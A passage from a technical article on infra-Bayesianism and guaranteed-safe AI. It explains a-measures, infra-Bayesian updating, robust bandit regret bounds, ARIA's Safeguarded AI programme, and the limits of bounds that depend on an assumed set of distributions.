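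Certificates for such choices are proofs by cases. Suppose the evidence is that P(A) is below 0.21 or above 0.79, so at least one of 0.21 − 1_A and 1_A − 0.79 is desirable. To show that a person should reject the sure 0.6, write the gain from switching to each bet as

(1 − 1_A) − 0.6 = (0.21 − 1_A) + 0.19,

1_A − 0.6 = (1_A − 0.79) + 0.19.

The bet against A is better than 0.6 in the first case, and the bet on A is better than 0.6 in the second. A verifier can check both lines without listing any distributions. But the cases multiply, so ten pieces of evidence with two alternatives each can require 1,024 cases, and each case needs its own ordinary linear certificate.

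## How do infra-Bayesianism and proposals for provably safe AI use the correspondence?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of how an agent can learn and decide when none of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly. Each hypothesis is a set that corresponds to a functional, as a credal set does, but the set may contain objects other than probability distributions. Proposals for provably safe AI use sets more simply, to describe what a system's environment might do.

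### An environment outside the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. If every hypothesis is false, the agent can still become almost certain of one of them. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9, but the coin is fair. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours 0.9 over 0.1 by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

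Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) argues in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that a sufficiently general agent is always in this position, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain others more complex than it. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the example of two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, so if both players learn well, at least one may face a strategy they had ruled out.

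Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" is the closed convex set of all distributions over bit sequences with this property. An agent can learn that the hypothesis holds and rely on it, even if the remaining bits follow no rule it could compute. The agent then chooses the policy with the largest lower expectation of reward.

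### Measures with an offset

Let rewards f lie between 0 and 1. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m = λμ is a probability distribution μ scaled by a number λ ≥ 0, and b ≥ 0 is a constant called the offset. It gives f the value

m(f) + b = λ·E_μ(f) + b.

A set of a-measures (m, b) defines a functional h, where h(f) is the smallest value of m(f) + b over the set. Different sets can define the same h, because adding a pair that never gives the smallest value leaves h unchanged. To get one set for each functional, we include every pair (m, b) that satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f, even if m gives some outcomes negative weight. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of this form for which h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1, and the a-measures in the set are enough to determine h.

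The duality theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between infradistributions on a compact metric space of outcomes and certain functionals h on the continuous functions from that space to [0, 1]. These are the functionals that are concave, monotone and uniformly continuous and satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

With finitely many outcomes, a short argument leads from the functional to the set. Let f₀ have all its values strictly between 0 and 1. Since h is concave, there are a linear function m and a constant b such that h(f) ≤ m(f) + b for all f, with equality at f₀. Raising f₀ slightly at one outcome cannot lower h, so m gives no outcome negative weight. Since h(0) = 0, setting f = 0 gives b ≥ 0. The pair (m, b) is therefore an a-measure, and continuity extends the result to the remaining f₀.

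The credal-set correspondence is the special case with no scaling and no offset:

| Pairs that determine h | Extra properties of h |
|---|---|
| λ = 1, b = 0 | homogeneous, and adding a constant to f adds it to h(f) |
| λ = 1, b ≥ 0 | adding a constant to f adds it to h(f) |
| λ ≥ 1, b = 0 | homogeneous |
| any λ ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | none |

The first row contains the lower expectations of credal sets. In the second row, a distribution's offset is its penalty, as in convex risk measures. The third row includes min(2·f(x), f(y)), which the domain-theoretic conditions exclude because no program can produce it.

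For a harm k between 0 and 1, the bound 1 − h(1 − k) ≤ c means that λ·E_μ(k) ≤ c + (λ + b − 1) for every a-measure (λμ, b) in the set. The guarantee is looser for a-measures with a large scale λ or offset b. As with penalties, a verifier can no longer add bounds on separate harms to bound their sum.

### An update that remembers the other branch

The scale and offset make updating consistent. In Diffractor's example, an agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The reward depends on which of two environments the agent is in, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is always 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

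Saying "tails" after tails is better in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. What remains is what to say after heads:

| Plan after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" after heads too. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

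The infra-Bayesian update keeps the reason. Let B be the observed event and let g be the reward that the agent's policy would have earned on the branches that did not occur. The update maps each pair (m, b) to

(m restricted to B, b + m(g outside B)).

COPY becomes a measure of total mass 0.5 with an offset of 0.5, because the tails branch would have contributed 0.5 × 1. REVERSE HEADS has the same mass but an offset of 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. These are the values in the table, so the agent still prefers "tails".

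This works in general because the updated functional h′ satisfies h′(f) = h(f on B, g elsewhere). Ranking rewards on B by h′ is therefore the same as using h to rank complete plans that all give g outside B. To restore h′(0) = 0 and h′(1) = 1, we subtract h′(0) and divide by h′(1) − h′(0), which doesn't change the ranking. If h′(1) = h′(0), nothing the agent earns after the observation can change its worst case, and the division is impossible. For a single probability distribution, g cancels out and the result is Bayes' rule.

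The scale depends on how probable the observation was under each distribution. If g = 0 and B has probability 0.2 under one distribution and 0.4 under another, the updated pairs have scales 1 and 2. Updating each member of a credal set separately discards this difference, which is why the firm in the two-toss example came to regret accepting a risk. Epstein and Schneider avoid such reversals by requiring the set to be rectangular. Infra-Bayesianism can start from any credal set, but the result of updating is generally not a credal set.

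A verifier therefore cannot treat an updated value as a guarantee about what happens after the observation. In the example, saying "tails" after heads has a value of 0.5 after normalisation, although COPY then gives a reward of 0. The value is still correct for ranking the options. The updated functional also depends on g, so two agents with the same evidence but different plans can end up with different functionals.

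### Learning which set is right

Later work studies how quickly an agent can learn which partial description holds. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm an unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Let V be the largest lower expectation of reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is T·V minus the learner's expected total reward.

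One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The city has to learn a setting whose guaranteed average waiting time is nearly as good as the best guarantee available to someone who knew the fixed averages. Kosoy proves that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T for problems with this kind of linear structure, so the average shortfall per round tends to 0. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats more general problems, using a coefficient that measures how much regret a learner risks from hypotheses that its observations can barely distinguish from its current estimate.

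These results left open how much computation learning takes. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a case in which arms and outcomes form balls and each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the average outcome. A simpler version of the learner shows the idea:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far.
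2. It plays an arm for which the ellipsoid contains no average outcome, if there is one. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst case over the ellipsoid is best.
3. After n rounds with that arm, it averages the outcomes and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average lies outside.

The averages have errors of about 1/√n, and the ellipsoid grows only about log n times because each enlargement multiplies its volume by at least a constant factor. Regret is therefore about n + T/√n, which is of order T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). The learner may never discover outcomes that the adversary avoids, but this does not increase its regret. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

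The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* is the first implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It stores only the corners of its infradistribution, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new corners. In a test where the agent had no probabilities for part of the uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. The tests covered only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so they provide little evidence about larger systems.

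### Criticisms of infra-Bayesianism

Worst-case reasoning need not paralyse an agent, though some critics think it must because almost any action could end in disaster. The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can still hold ordinary probabilities over hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis may put a tiny upper bound on the chance of a stroke in the next minute, and an agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly.

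A second dispute concerns environments that respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars. Diffractor represents the predictor by a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction, and adds a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction receives the highest possible reward. The adversary then avoids environments with wrong predictions, and the agent does best by taking only the closed box. Critics object that the rule builds in the desired answer. An alternative for agents that minimise harm is to give contradictory histories no probability, so that they add no harm and the adversary has no reason to choose them. This removes the artificial reward, but the modeller must still decide which histories count as contradictory.

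The most serious doubt is whether the theory is relevant to advanced AI systems, which may not resemble idealised agents closely enough for theorems about such agents to apply. Infra-Bayesianism also does not yet handle traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. The recent bandit results address the complaint that the theory had produced mostly definitions, but they don't cover traps, because a bandit has no lasting state.

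### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues take a different approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

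The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The adversary's loop from the section on programs is a small example with all three components. The loop is the world model, the indicator of "harmed" is the specification, and the verifier proves the bound of 0.06 by checking one superinvariant.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. A set and a distribution give different guarantees. Suppose one model gives a violation probability of 0.001 and another gives 0.2. The set yields a bound of 0.2, which holds if either model is right. A distribution with weight 0.99 on the first model yields about 0.003. That figure is correct only as an average over the models, and it depends on the weights.

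The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For example, a bound on a robot arm's collisions needs a model of how people move near the arm, but not of the factory's accounts. Where feasible, the model should also overapproximate these effects conservatively. For credal sets, this means replacing a set with a larger one that is easier to describe, which never lowers the upper expectation.

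### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple (known as davidad) also led a programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million for the programme. The first technical area develops a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. The theory projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* include work at the University of Kent on types for the quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs, which is close to the expectation transformers described earlier.

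The second technical area was meant to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities that the workflow needs. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the selection for this area's second phase because progress over the last four or five frontier models had convinced the programme's leaders that many of these capabilities would soon arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025).

Nora Ammann now directs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has expanded its first technical area and is turning towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In 2026 the programme committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct, including systems to contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

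This choice of targets makes uncertainty about the world model easier to handle. The text of a program is known exactly, so many of its properties need no credal set. Hardware faults, users and attackers still introduce uncertainty, and there would be much more of it in a model of a hospital or a power grid.

### When reality lies outside the set

The main objection to all these guarantees is that a bound is only as reliable as the assumption that the true distribution lies in the set. In the adversary's loop, the proof that the probability of harm is at most 0.06 assumes that the system stops safely with probability 0.9 in each round. If the true probability is 0.8, the worst-case probability of harm is 1/9, or about 0.11. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the assumption and the proof itself is valid.

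Conservative overapproximation makes the claim safer but weakens the bound. A set that also allows 0.8 supports only a bound of 1/9. The set of all distributions is certain to contain the true one, but its worst case is the largest possible harm. Using any smaller set requires somebody to judge from evidence about the world which distributions to exclude, and a verifier cannot check that judgement by examining the functional.

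Infra-Bayesianism requires only that reality have some property that a hypothesis describes, not that it match any hypothesis in full, and the agent can learn which property holds. But the regret bounds still depend on the assumption that every distribution the adversary picks lies in the credal sets of one hypothesis in the class. The objection then becomes that the class may contain no hypothesis that is both true and informative enough to give a useful bound.

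Data can also provide evidence against the set. In the three-outcome system, the upper probability of a severe outcome is 0.05. Suppose a score starts at 1 and, after each run, is multiplied by 2.9 if the outcome was severe and by 0.9 otherwise. The factor has upper expectation 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 1, so it is an e-variable. If the true distribution stays in the set on every run, the score after any fixed number of runs is at least 620 with probability at most 1/620. Ten severe outcomes in fifty runs would bring the score to about 622, strong evidence that the set is wrong. This test helps with frequent failures that a system can survive, but not with a disaster that must never happen, because the evidence would come only after the disaster.
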